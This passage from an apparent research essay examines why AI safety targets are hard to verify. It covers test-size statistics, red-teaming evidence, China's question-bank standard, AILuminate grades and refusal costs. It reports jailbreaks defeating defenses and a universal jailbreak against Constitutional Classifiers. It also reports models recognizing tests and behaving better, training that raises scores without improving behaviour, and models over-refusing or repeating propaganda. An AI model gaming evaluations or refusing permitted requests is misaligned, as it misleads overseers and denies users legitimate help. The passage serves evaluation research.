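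A target can be appropriate even if it is impossible to verify before the system has been in service for a very long time. Littlewood and Strigini consider a failure rate of one in a billion per hour quite reasonable for a critical aircraft system, because it works out to about a 10% chance of one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years.

Butler and Finelli see two options: relax the requirement to a level that engineers can test, or stop expecting experiments to confirm it. "Neither option is very appealing," they write. Littlewood and Strigini prefer to design the surrounding system so that it doesn't rely so heavily on software. Under British nuclear guidance at the time, engineers could never assume that safety-critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands. If a plant needed a lower risk, it also needed other protection. Littlewood and Strigini also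 recommend keeping safety functions simple and separate from other functions, and making small changes to proven designs.

People who cite the paper often treat one in 10,000 as a universal limit, but *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2011) says that the limit depends on the system and on how much evidence people can afford to collect. By 2011, computers were fast enough to simulate very long tests, so other doubts mattered more, such as whether the program that checked the results was correct.

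### More trials, but of what?

That change is even more important for language models. Companies already answer billions of requests a day, so they could probably run three billion test prompts. But another model would, in practice, have to judge the three billion answers. If it wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, people would have 300,000 false alarms to sort through. If it failed to recognize some kind of harm, the tested model could finish with no recorded failures, however many prompts it answered.

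A test with no failures is also evidence only about the kind of input it used. Kaur compared AdvBench and another well-known suite, HarmBench, with 9,089 real user queries and found that the test prompts were about three times as similar to each other as to the real queries. This doesn't mean that the test prompts are unlike real attacks, which they are supposed to imitate, and Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks to compare them with.

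Similarity within a test also makes the number of trials misleading, because developers often write many variants of the same prompt. If 520 prompts come in families of 25, with a correlation of 0.1 between the results in a family, the standard correction divides the number by

1 + (25 − 1) × 0.1 = 3.4.

The test then carries about as much information as 153 independent prompts, and the bound rises from 0.57% to very roughly 2%.

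Attackers are a bigger problem, because they look for whatever the testers missed. Defenses that seemed nearly perfect in earlier tests have repeatedly failed when researchers adapted their attacks to them.

Companies can hire people to attack the model, but Kaur warns against counting each prompt they write as a separate trial. An expert who sends 100 prompts, each based on the answer to the last, has run one trial. How much evidence that trial provides depends on how well the expert can distinguish safe models from unsafe ones. Suppose a team can break 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptably safe ones. If it fails to break a new model, the odds that the model is unsafe fall by a factor of nine. A fixed test would need about 4,400 prompts with no harmful answers to lower the odds as much, if "unsafe" means one harmful answer in 1,000 and "safe" means half that rate. But if the team also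 breaks 85% of the safe models, its failure to break a new one lowers the odds by a factor of only 1.5.

To learn these percentages, a company has to test its red team on models it already knows to be unsafe or safe. Kaur says labs routinely build unsafe reference models but almost never report how often their testers break them. Even this check can mislead if the new model recognizes that it is being tested and behaves better than usual.

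### Repeated attempts

An attacker who fails can also try again. The table shows how the chance of at least one success grows with the number of tries if each try is independent of the others.

| Success rate per try | 10 tries | 100 tries | 1,000 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.6% | 63% | almost 100% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% |
| 0.001% | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% |

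An attacker who tries 1,000 times has a 1% chance of succeeding if each try has about a one in 100,000 chance, and testers would need 300,000 trials without a success to confirm a rate that low. The company could instead close the account after ten tries. If each try has a 0.1% chance of success, this limit reduces the attacker's overall chance from 63% to 1%. That is as effective as making each try 100 times less likely to succeed, and it is much easier to test. The limit works less well if attackers open many accounts or share what they learn, and it doesn't work at all if they can download the model and run it themselves.

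Whether real tries are independent depends on what varies between them. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent the same 313 harmful queries to five small open models 10,000 times each, without jailbreaks. Models choose their words partly at random, so the answer to the same query can differ each time.

| Model | Queries with a harmful answer on one try | Within 10,000 tries |
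|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

For the "one try" column, Angell and colleagues had each model pick its most likely word at each step, so those results aren't quite the same as results from the first of the 10,000 tries. Still, a test with one answer per query would have missed most of the queries that can go wrong. The safest model after one try was also the safest after 10,000, but Llama-3.1-8B looked slightly safer than Qwen2.5-7B after one try and less safe after 1,000.

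More than four-fifths of the queries never got a harmful answer from Olmo-3-7B, so repeating a query doesn't always work. An average failure rate of 0.1% could mean that every query gets a harmful answer one time in 1,000, in which case someone who keeps sending the same query will probably succeed. It could also mean that one query in 1,000 always gets a harmful answer and the rest never do. Repeating a query is then useless, though attackers can still share the one that works. A company that reports only the average doesn't reveal which of these situations it faces.

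The calculation is harder for agents, which take many steps to finish a task, because an agent that fails at one step may be able to resume from there. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) studies certificates that put an upper limit on the chance that an agent completes a dangerous task within a given number of attempts. According to the paper, these certificates shouldn't be treated as unconditional safety claims, because they rest on assumptions that audits don't test. Changing those assumptions can greatly change the number of attempts a certificate allows.

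Ordinary users also run into errors when they use a model repeatedly. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The best five models got 96% to 98% right on a single try. The questions come in groups of four close variants, and when a model had to be right consistently across variants and repeated tries, those five averaged 86% and the best scored 92%.

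Part of this drop is arithmetic, since a model that is right 97% of the time gets four answers in a row right only 89% of the time if its errors are independent. The questions are also harder for models than everyday ones, because Kelly and colleagues built the test from questions that at least one model had already got wrong. But in every family, each of these five models got the answer right at least once, so the errors came more from inconsistency than from a lack of ability. The test doesn't measure safety, but a model could likewise be able to follow a safety rule and still break it on some tries.

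### When the model changes

Littlewood and Strigini point out that a fix can introduce a new fault, and that engineers have to run the repaired program for a long time before they can be confident it hasn't. AI companies regularly replace their models, and retraining may change how a model responds to requests unrelated to the reason for the change. Strictly speaking, a company that claims at most one failure in a million trials needs three million trials without a failure for each version.

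A lab could probably automate most of those trials, but not months of experience with real attackers, and a month-old model has at most a month of that. Evidence about the old model is still useful if the new one is similar, but Littlewood and Strigini found no convincing way to measure similarity for software in general. Measuring it seems at least as hard for language models, since nobody can list everything that changed between versions.

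### Forecasting failures nobody has seen

Testers who can't wait for rare failures can try to predict them from near misses. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025), a study mostly by researchers at Anthropic, does this using a query's elicitation probability, the chance that the model shows the unwanted behavior when sent that query. This probability gives testers more information than a pass or a fail, because two queries may both get a refusal when tried once, even if one would get dangerous instructions one time in 100 and the other one time in a billion.

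Most of the danger comes from the few queries with the highest elicitation probabilities, and a larger set of queries will usually contain a worse one. Jones and colleagues found that if p is the elicitation probability of the most dangerous query in a set, −ln p tends to shrink by the same factor each time the set becomes ten times larger. They fit this pattern to the ten most dangerous queries in a small test and extend it to a larger set.

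To illustrate the method with invented numbers, suppose the worst of 100 queries causes a failure one time in a million, and the worst of 1,000 does so one time in 10,000. If p is the probability of failure, −ln p has fallen from 13.8 to 9.2, a factor of 1.5. If each further tenfold increase in queries reduces it by the same factor, it will be 6.1 for 10,000 queries and 4.1 for 100,000, so the worst of 100,000 queries should cause a failure about one time in 60. A tester who had sent each of the 1,000 queries once would probably have seen no failures and might have concluded that the model was safe.

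The team tested the method on requests for instructions to make ten dangerous chemicals and nine biological substances. When they used 900 queries to predict the risk from the most dangerous of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value. Across all settings, including smaller tests, 72% were that close. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method. In most of these experiments, the team measured the chance of a specific harmful sentence or keyword, because this takes much less computation than sampling and judging whole answers.

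This accuracy is impressive for failures that nobody had seen, and it is enough to warn a company that it will have a problem, but not to certify that a model meets a near-certain target. If the forecast failure rate is one in a million, the true rate could easily be one in 100,000, and about one forecast in seven is too high or too low by more than a factor of ten. The method also relies on people sending the same kinds of queries after release as in the test. Jones and colleagues didn't test it against attackers who adapt to the model.

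They suggest that a forecast for billions of queries would need only slightly more extrapolation. Butler and Finelli's argument is a reason for more caution. An experiment can show that a forecasting method works where failures are common enough to count, but checking it at a failure rate of one in a billion requires the enormous test that the method was supposed to replace. The line might stay straight that far, but the current evidence covers only query sets up to about 1,000 times larger than the test.

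Angell and colleagues measured rare failures on a given query with 10 to 20 times fewer samples than simply repeating the query would require. They alter the model's internal activity to make it less safe, collect harmful answers from this version, and correct for how much more often it produces them. If the altered model is 1,000 times more likely than the original to give a certain harmful answer, each such answer counts as one-thousandth of a failure. With 500 samples, they could estimate failure rates of around one in 10,000. An outside tester would need access to the model's internals to do this. They also found that harmless rewording of a query could change its failure rate by several orders of magnitude, so a precise estimate for one wording is a poor guide to the failure rate for another.

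Other researchers are trying to make such estimates more trustworthy. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) proposes a way to score estimates of probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, and testers can set it to penalize underestimates more than overestimates. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) instead trains the model so that a small test predicts its worst case more accurately. That could be useful if the model stays predictable in real use, but Goodhart's law gives some reason for doubt, because the training rewards the model for agreeing with the forecast.

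### Proof instead of tests

A proof can cover every possible input, including ones that no tester has thought of. It can also make testing much easier when it covers only part of a program. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) describes a method that proves a program correct on most inputs and tests it on the rest. If the unproven inputs make up a share w of all use, and the program fails on a share r of those, its total failure rate is

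w × r.

Showing a failure rate below one in a billion by testing alone would take about three billion runs without a failure. If a proof covers all but one in a million inputs, the failure rate on the remaining inputs only has to be below one in 1,000, and about 3,000 runs on those inputs without a failure are enough to show that.

For a language model, the difficulty is finding a statement worth proving. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), whose co-authors include Russell and Max Tegmark, propose an approach in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* that needs three things:

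- a world model, which is a mathematical description of how the AI system's actions affect the world
- a safety specification, which defines mathematically which effects are acceptable
- a verifier, which produces a proof, or at least a proven limit on the probability of failure, that the system meets the specification if the world model is right.

The objection that proofs on this scale would take far too much labor is much weaker than it used to be. Kelly and colleagues' list of recent achievements by language models includes machine-checked progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, and a proof of the generalized Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture connected with prime numbers. That proof is in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step.

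Machine checking also helps with mistakes in proofs, one of two problems that Littlewood and Strigini raised in 1993. They expected better techniques to reduce such mistakes greatly. The other problem, which they considered more fundamental, is that a proof applies to a formal description of a system and its surroundings, and that description may be wrong.

Nobody has stated "this answer won't help anyone make a biological weapon" as exactly as mathematicians have stated the Riemann hypothesis, which is still unproven. The same paragraph about growing bacteria could help one reader with homework and give another a missing step toward a weapon. To tell these cases apart, a specification would have to account for what the reader already knows and intends to do, and the world model would have to predict what happens next. A developer could use a much stricter rule, such as forbidding any mention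 of bacteria, but a model that followed it would be useless to doctors and biologists. AI may help people write better specifications, but someone still has to judge whether they describe the right thing, because a proof checker can't.

A simple inequality shows how much this matters:

P(failure) ≤ P(failure if the assumptions hold) + P(the assumptions are wrong).

A perfect proof rules out disaster only if its specification and world model are right. If there is a 1% chance that one of them misses something important, the proof alone can't show that the risk is below 1%. The real risk may be much lower, because a wrong assumption doesn't always lead to disaster.

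The second term is much smaller when the claim is narrow. A developer might prove that an agent can't send money without a password, or that a program never writes outside its allotted memory. These are properties of software, which people can describe exactly, and they hold no matter what a malicious email causes the model to attempt. Such proofs fit Littlewood and Strigini's advice to isolate the safety functions and keep them simple, and they don't require proving anything about the language model itself.

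In 2011, Littlewood and Strigini complained that nobody was recording how often a "proved" property later turned out to be false. Without such a record, an engineer who estimates a 1% chance that a proof about a real system rests on a wrong assumption is mostly guessing.

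## What a pass mark does to tests and to models

A test too short to show that an AI system is almost certainly safe can still make systems safer, because developers may have to improve their models to pass it. They may also find easier ways to pass. China is a good place to look for both effects, because its regulators can keep a chatbot offline until they are satisfied with it and its standards body has published pass marks.

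### China's three question banks

The Standardization Administration of China issued the national standard GB/T 45654-2025 in April 2025, and it took effect that November. Under the standard, companies are supposed to build three banks of test questions and update each at least once a month.

| Question bank | Smallest bank | Smallest sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions that might draw out harmful content | 2,000 | 1,000 | At least 90% of answers acceptable |
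| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 | 300 | At most 5% refused |

For the first bank, people grade one sample of answers, and keyword lists or classification models grade another. An answer fails if it contains any of 31 listed risks, which include incitement to subvert state power, harm to the national image, discrimination, and breaches of trade secrets or privacy. The list includes the promotion of terrorism but doesn't name chemical or biological weapons. The bank of questions to refuse has to cover only 17 of these risks, under the headings of "socialist core values" and discrimination. Much of what the 95% mark measures is therefore political censorship, which few people who worry about AI catastrophes would call safety. But developers face similar incentives whatever the forbidden answers are about.

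The bank of 2,000 questions goes with the 90% mark, and a model can pass by answering them acceptably. News reports sometimes merge the first two rows of the table. For example, 9to5Mac's *Apple Intelligence will be tested with 2,000 questions it must not answer* (2025), which relays a Wall Street Journal story, applies the 95% mark to that bank.

Only the 90% rule is in the standard's main text, while the 95% and 5% figures are in an annex marked "for reference". The main text just requires a model to refuse questions that are obviously extreme or obviously seek illegal content, and to answer all others. The whole standard is only recommended, as the T in its code indicates. Companies probably take it seriously anyway, because one of its purposes is to support the registration that public chatbots need.

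A service that refuses 285 of 300 questions barely passes. The 95% confidence interval for its true refusal rate on questions of that kind is about 92% to 97%. The table shows how likely a service is to pass if testers draw 300 questions at random from a large bank.

| True refusal rate | Chance of passing |
|---|---|
| 93% | 10% |
| 95% | 57% |
| 97% | 98% |

A company that wants to be sure of passing therefore has to aim for about 97%, so the mark is slightly stricter than it looks. But the mark becomes looser if the company can retake the test. If each attempt used a new random sample, a service with a true rate of 93% would more likely than not pass by its seventh attempt without improving.

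Very small samples can be much more misleading. Frank (2026), in *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, compared how models handle sensitive questions about China and matching questions about other places. With eight questions of each kind, Baidu's ERNIE model seemed to censor the Chinese topics 50 percentage points less often than the others. With 32 of each kind, it censored them 74 points more often.

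### Who writes and runs the tests

Companies write many of the questions. *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics* lists a set of test questions among the documents that companies submit when they register a model. Its author, Bit Wise, is a pseudonymous contributor to the newsletter ChinaTalk who interviewed Chinese lawyers in 2024. Companies also helped write the standard, whose drafters include Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei Cloud and DeepSeek, along with universities and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security. The companies' knowledge of what models can do is useful, but they have little reason to propose a pass mark they would fail.

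The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, then runs its own tests. Companies give its provincial offices accounts on the unreleased service. Euronews (2024), citing the Financial Times, reports that officials ask about political topics and President Xi Jinping. Some lawyers told Bit Wise that the CAC has outsourced the testing, but they did not say to whom. At the time of the interviews, the CAC had not officially said what it tests, so its tests may differ from those in the standard.

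If the CAC is unhappy with a model, the company fine-tunes it and resubmits it, sometimes several times. One lawyer told Bit Wise that this makes it almost impossible to fail. The CAC publishes only the successes. Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026) counts 72 new services and 49 applications in the notice for March and April 2026. Outsiders don't know how many attempts these took, or whether the later versions were safer or just better prepared for the test.

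9to5Mac relays a report that specialized agencies now help companies pass the test. The standard itself encourages similar preparation. Among the measures a company may take to make its model safer, it lists building a bank of risky test questions and using it to "optimize the model". This is sensible if the company keeps other questions for the final test, since otherwise it would be training the model on the test itself.

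### What happened to Chinese models

Chinese models refuse more political questions than other models do. Pan and Xu (2026) asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, 100 times each, in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*. When the questions were in Chinese, the four Chinese models refused between 10% and 60% of the time, and the other five refused at most 2.8% of the time. The gap was much smaller for less sensitive topics, so general caution can't explain all of the difference. Some models also gave false answers. One described Liu Xiaobo, the Nobel Peace Prize winner whom the Chinese government imprisoned, as a Japanese scientist who had contributed to nuclear weapons technology.

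Pan and Xu caution that their comparison can't prove that regulation caused the difference. The comparison is even weaker evidence about the 95% mark, because three of the four Chinese models date from 2023, before the government published the guidelines the standard builds on.

In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) ran a more controlled test by changing one detail of a request at a time. Chinese models were much more likely to refuse a political request if it concerned China than if it concerned a foreign or fictional place. They were also more likely to refuse help with organizing people than with expressing an opinion, even when the gathering was peaceful and supported the government. The models could tell criticism from organizing, but they still refused some requests that only criticized the government. Liu and colleagues had predicted this, because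 a company risks punishment for a forbidden answer but not for an unnecessary refusal. A minimum refusal rate on its own would strengthen that incentive to refuse.

Models with high refusal rates were not always hard to trick. Liu and colleagues found that the models that refused most were not the hardest to trick. *ELBench* (Jiang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models for use in education. The Chinese models refused between 94.7% and 99.7% of the requests they should have refused, and the American ones between 39.5% and 50.4%. Yet several of the Chinese models scored only 40% to 70% on 100 jailbreak prompts.

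The Chinese range begins almost exactly at the 95% pass mark, as one would expect if developers were aiming for it. That may be a coincidence, since Jiang and colleagues used their own questions. Their test also favors Chinese models because it counts refusing some content that is sensitive mainly in China as correct. Chinese models still led on content that is harmful anywhere, but by a smaller margin.

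A model can also stop refusing questions without answering them more openly. Frank asked several generations of Alibaba's Qwen models 16 accusatory or provocative questions in Chinese about topics such as Tiananmen Square and Xinjiang. Another AI model rated how closely each answer followed the Communist Party's account, from 1 (neutral) to 5 (pure propaganda).

| Model | Released | Refusals | Average rating of the other answers |
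|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | September 2024 | 1 of 16 | 4.33 |
| Qwen3-8B | April 2025 | 4 of 16 | 4.83 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | February 2026 | 0 of 16 | 5.00 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | February 2026 | 0 of 16 | 5.00 |

An auditor who counted only refusals would conclude that the newest models were the least censored. The ratings are rough, because in a related task the AI judge labeled 43 answers as politically evasive and a human agreed on only 14. Four small models from one company are also too few to establish a trend. But the pattern is consistent with China's rules. An answer that repeats the official account isn't a refusal, and it is unlikely to contain any of the 31 listed risks, so it can satisfy both the 5% limit and the 90% rule.

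### What AILuminate's grades reward

Outside China, the closest equivalent to a common exam is AILuminate, a set of safety tests from MLCommons, a nonprofit whose members include AI companies and universities. It gives grades instead of a single pass mark. Testers send a system prompts in 12 categories, such as violent crime, self-harm and indiscriminate weapons, and a set of AI models judges whether each answer breaks the rules. As Ghosh, Luger and colleagues (2025) explain in *AILUMINATE*, the grade mostly depends on how the system's share of violating answers compares with that of a reference system:

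relative score = share of violating answers / reference system's share.

The reference is the worse score of the two best-scoring small models with openly available weights. Only the "Excellent" grade is independent of the reference, since it always requires fewer than 0.1% violating answers.

MLCommons' *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5* gives the boundaries for one release as percentages, which imply a reference system with about 15.4% violating answers.

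| Grade | Compared with the reference | Violating answers in this release |
|---|---|---|
| Excellent | No comparison | Up to 0.1% |
| Very Good | Up to half as many | 0.1% to 7.7% |
| Good | Half to one and a half times as many | 7.7% to 23.1% |
| Fair | One and a half to three times as many | 23.1% to 46.3% |
| Poor | More than three times as many | Above 46.3% |

A developer that cut violations from 7% to 0.2%, a 35-fold reduction, would stay at Very Good, while one that cut them from 7.8% to 7.6% would move up a grade. A developer that cares only about the grade therefore has reason to work on small gains near a boundary, but little reason to try to get from 7.7% to 0.1% unless it expects to get all the way. "Good" is also a generous label for a system that may break the rules in more than one answer in five.

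The wide bands are partly justified, because the measurements are not precise enough for narrow ones. Ghosh and colleagues say the error in a system's score can span several grades. They also expect the reference system to improve, so a developer whose own system does not improve may drop a grade. MLCommons also reports scores within each band, so a buyer who checks the score as well as the grade can see a 35-fold improvement.

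*AILuminate Security* (Goel, Parrish and colleagues, October 2025) reports results for 39 open-weight models that testers attacked with widely known jailbreaks. MLCommons withheld the models' names. On average, 79.9% of answers were acceptable without jailbreaks and 60.1% with them. Every model did worse under attack, and 35 dropped at least one grade, including five that fell from Good to Poor. No model was graded Excellent before the attacks, and none was graded above Good during them.

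Goel and colleagues warn against reading these grades as measures of risk, because an attacker needs to succeed only once. The average also depends on which attacks the testers include, and adding weak ones makes every system look better. Ghosh and colleagues describe an experiment in which a company that tests AI defenses adapted its prompts to the system it was attacking, raising their success rate from 8% to 78% in fewer than five rounds of automatic improvement.

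The AI judge was unreliable. On a set of answers that people had already graded, it passed 17.1% of the violating ones and failed 29.7% of the acceptable ones. If those rates applied to every system, a system that never broke a rule would appear to break one about 30% of the time, which is worse than the average system scored before the attacks. The judge must therefore have made fewer mistakes on ordinary answers than on the graded set. Goel and colleagues say the judge is less accurate than they would accept for a finished benchmark, but consistent enough to compare systems. It makes too many errors to determine whether a system's violation rate is above or below 0.1%.

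### The cost of blocking too much

AILuminate's grade counts only violating answers, so a system that refused everything would in principle be graded Excellent, though it would be useless to its users. Even a system that refuses far less often can have serious drawbacks if it refuses too much.

Suppose that one request in 10,000 is harmful, and that a filter catches 99% of harmful requests but also wrongly blocks 1% of the rest. Out of a million requests, 100 are harmful and the filter stops 99 of them. It also blocks 1% of the other 999,900, or 9,999 harmless requests. The share of blocks that are right is

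99 / (99 + 9,999) ≈ 1%.

The filter seems 99% accurate, yet 99 of every 100 people it blocks have done nothing wrong.

Raising the filter's catch rate further can make this worse. A more sensitive filter might catch 99.9% of harmful requests but wrongly block 2% of the others. It would block about 11,000 more harmless requests for each additional harmful one it stopped. Whether that is worth it depends on how much harm the request could do, but a minimum catch rate alone gives a company no reason to consider this.

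The company can also build a better filter, and Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers show how much that can help. Anthropic trains these filters on artificial examples generated from a written list of what is and isn't allowed. An early version held up well against attackers but refused too many harmless requests and took too much computing to run. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) describe an improved version in *Constitutional Classifiers*. In a test with 10,000 artificial jailbreak attempts, the classifiers cut the success rate from 86% to 4.4%. Refusals in ordinary use rose by 0.38 percentage points, and running the model took 23.7% more computing.

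When Anthropic let the public attack a demonstration version in February 2025, four people passed all eight challenges within a week. At least one of them used a universal jailbreak, a single method that works on many questions. The 4.4% figure reflected a real improvement, but it was a poor guide to what a determined person could do.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor. A detector that uses little compute monitors the model's internal activity in every conversation. It passes only the suspicious conversations to a more compute-intensive classifier, which evaluates the question and answer together. This version refused 0.05% of ordinary traffic and increased compute by about 1%. Attackers spent over 1,700 hours on it without finding a universal jailbreak.

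The table applies these refusal rates to the invented example, generously assuming that each filter catches 99 of the 100 harmful requests and that every added refusal is a mistake.

| Harmless requests blocked | Wrong blocks per million requests | Share of blocks that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (the example above) | 9,999 | 1% |
| 0.38% (first classifiers) | 3,800 | 2.5% |
| 0.05% (successor) | 500 | 17% |
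| 0.01% | 100 | 50% |

Five out of six of the successor's blocks would still be mistakes, though it would wrongly refuse only one user request in 2,000. Anthropic cut both cost and refusals between the two versions, so stricter protection doesn't always mean more false refusals. A company that has to report both blocked attacks and false refusals has a reason to look for such improvements. If it only has to report blocked attacks, refusing more requests is much easier.

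### Training for the test

A developer can also raise a score by training the model on material like the test, and an experiment at Anthropic shows what may go wrong. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov and colleagues (2026) tried several ways of training older Claude models to behave well. They tested the models on fictional dilemmas that gave them a chance to misbehave, and audited their behavior separately.

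Training directly on cases like those in the test improved the test score but not the audit results. The models had apparently learned to handle that kind of case without becoming better behaved in general. Training the model to advise people who face ethical dilemmas cut misbehavior on the test to about zero, even though the test looks quite different, with the model itself in the difficult situation. Training on documents about the principles that Anthropic wants Claude to follow also helped, as did stories about AIs that behave well.

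If Anthropic had looked only at the test, it could have chosen the first method and believed that its models were safer. A regulator who saw only the final score could make the same mistake. Aiming for a high score may still be useful, since the second method also produced an excellent one and some alignment training evidently carries over to new situations. But direct practice is the obvious choice for a company with a deadline and a pass mark, especially when it already has a set of questions.

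### Paired limits and fresh questions

Test designers know about these problems and can reduce them. According to Asia Business Daily's *What Are President Xi Jinping's Achievements?*, China's 5% limit on false refusals is meant to stop chatbots from avoiding all political topics. Jiang and colleagues provide some evidence that companies can meet both limits at once. Their test included 250 harmless questions that sound sensitive. All nine models answered nearly all of them, including the Chinese models that refused almost everything they were supposed to.

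*Benchmarking LLM Compliance with China AI Generated Content Regulations* (2026) attributes some models' high scores to their refusal of ambiguous or borderline requests, which is compatible with what Jiang and colleagues found. China's standard requires one bank of questions that a model should refuse and another of questions it should answer, and a company that writes its own banks can leave out any question people might disagree about. A model can then refuse every borderline question in real use without lowering its test score. A regulator could close this gap by adding a third bank of borderline questions and publishing how the model handles them, without setting a pass mark.

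The standard also limits the use of filters to improve a score. Asia Business Daily reports that companies build extra software to replace a model's answers in real time. The 90% rule applies to the model's output before this processing, so in principle the company has to improve the model itself. The score is therefore more informative about the model but less informative about the service that people use.

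Fresh questions make it harder for models to pass by memorization. China asks for monthly updates, but a company that writes the questions for its own model knows them in advance. MLCommons has a better approach. It says developers can practice on 12,000 public prompts, while the official test uses another 12,000 that it keeps private. It also forbids developers from tuning a system to refuse the tested topics selectively, and can permanently ban a system from the benchmark for breaking its rules. The jailbreak results for the 39 systems lack some of this protection, because the testers built their attacks from the public practice prompts.

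Private questions don't help much if they closely resemble the public ones, because a model can learn the style of a test. For the same reason, a model could pass China's updated question bank every month if the company only reworded last month's questions. The separate audits in Anthropic's experiment revealed more because they measured behavior differently.

A regulator can at least estimate how much familiarity inflates a score by giving the same model old and new questions of equal difficulty. If the model refuses 98% of the old questions and 91% of the new ones, about seven points of the older score probably came from familiarity. The regulator could publish that difference beside the score. Inspectors of English ambulance services made a similar estimate of how much of the reported improvement came from altered response times.

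## What strict targets do to reporting and decisions

Retraining a model for the test can meet a target without making the model much safer. The people who run a system can also leave failures out of the record, as English ambulance staff in effect did when they altered recorded response times. They can give an official estimate that the evidence doesn't support, or define failure so narrowly that the target no longer applies. All of these have happened in other industries, but it is harder to show that strict targets caused them.

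### Bonuses for reporting no injuries

In March 2005 an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 workers and injured 180. The refinery had tied bonuses to low injury rates, and an independent panel later found that workers feared reprisals if they reported risky conditions. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for the US Congress, opens *Workplace Safety and Health* (2012) with this case and asks whether such bonuses make workers hide injuries.

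One review found very little research on whether safety incentives affect injury reporting. Of 26 studies published between 2001 and 2011, six examined safety incentives, and only two of those looked at reporting. Neither found an effect, but only one, a survey of nurses in two states, tested bonuses for low injury rates. The other tested rewards for safe behavior. The survey also relied on nurses' memories of how often injuries were reported where they worked, which may have been wrong.

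Three of the remaining studies found that incentives reduced injury rates. But the reported rate also falls when more workers leave their injuries unreported, and none of the three studies measured how much reporting had changed. Several of the more than 50 experts and officials GAO interviewed suspected that bonuses discourage reporting, especially when the injury is easy to hide or a whole team would lose the reward.

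GAO estimated that 22% of American manufacturers paid bonuses for low injury rates in 2010. Nearly three-quarters of these manufacturers rewarded workers for reporting no injuries, which makes zero the target. Among manufacturers that did contract work, 38% had such bonuses if potential customers had asked for their injury rates, compared with 13% if customers hadn't asked. Customers who ask for injury rates may therefore encourage bonuses that make those rates less reliable.

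### Punishing the person who reports

A later survey suggests that punishment matters more than bonuses. In *Safety, Incentives, and the Reporting of Work-Related Injuries Among Union Carpenters*, Lipscomb, Nolan and colleagues (2013) surveyed 1,020 apprentices in and around Chicago and St. Louis. The table, calculated from the survey's counts, gives the share who said that people on their current site reported injuries always or most of the time.

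| Policy on the site | With the policy | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Discipline for workers who get injured | 24% | 48% |
| Rewards for individuals without injuries | 56% | 45% |
| Rewards for groups with few reported injuries | 57% | 46% |
| Rewards for supervisors with few reported injuries | 47% | 47% |
| Discipline for workers who don't report injuries | 48% | 46% |

Injury reporting was half as common where employers disciplined injured workers, but somewhat more common where they rewarded individuals or groups for low injury numbers. The rewards probably didn't make workers more willing to report injuries. Sites with rewards also tended to coach workers on safety, so they may have been better run. The apprentices disagreed about rewards. One described the attitude on site as "Don't report it and we'll get a bonus at 100 days," while another wrote that people try harder when there are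 prizes.

The last row suggests that punishing concealment may not help a regulator get accurate reports under a strict target, because the threat of discipline for not reporting made no clear difference. But all these figures are the apprentices' impressions of what their coworkers did, and only about 70 of the apprentices worked where employers disciplined injured workers.

*Construction Workers' Reasons for Not Reporting Work-Related Injuries* (Moore, Cigularov and colleagues, 2013) surveyed plumbers and pipe workers. Of the 135 who responded, 36 had at some point failed to report an injury. The most common reason, given by 26, was that the injury was small. Nine feared that contractors wouldn't hire them again if they filed a claim, and five wanted a safety bonus. Only 22% of those who received the survey returned it, so these numbers are rough, but the bonus seems to have been one of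 the lesser reasons.

An older study that Moore and colleagues summarize comes closer to testing an unrealistic target. At a manufacturing company, 30% of workers had lost time or gone on restricted duties because of an injury, but the official log recorded injuries for only 5%. Glenn Pransky and colleagues concluded that senior managers had set unrealistic goals for the number of recorded injuries and that the resulting incentive program discouraged accurate reporting. They relied on interviews and a worker survey and had no comparison group with easier goals.

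Employers can also leave out injuries that workers did report. Tahira Probst and two colleagues checked the official injury logs of 37 construction companies building a semiconductor factory against the records of a shared insurance program. According to *Why Workers Hesitate to Report Their Work-Related Musculoskeletal Symptoms*, companies with a poor safety climate failed to log 81% of the injuries they should have, compared with 47% at companies with a good one. If two such companies each had 100 injuries to log, the first would log 19 and the second 53, and a regulator who trusted the logs would conclude that the company with the poor safety climate was almost three times as safe.

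The results from Probst's team show that a zero target would be very hard to check from the logs, even at well-run companies. They don't show that a zero target makes reporting worse, because the team measured safety climate, not strict targets.

### Zero on British building sites

Many large British construction companies have adopted slogans such as "Zero Harm" and "Target Zero". Sherratt (2014), in *Exploring 'Zero Target' safety programmes in the UK construction industry*, noted that such programs may inspire some people but cause others to disengage from a goal they consider unattainable. Holden Karnofsky has much the same worry about AI safety targets.

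In *UK construction safety*, Sherratt and Dainty (2017) compared four years of official accident data for large contractors with and without a zero policy. Working under a zero policy appeared to make a fatal or life-changing accident slightly more likely. They call this a possible "zero paradox" but urge caution. Critics of zero targets often cite this result, but it is weak.

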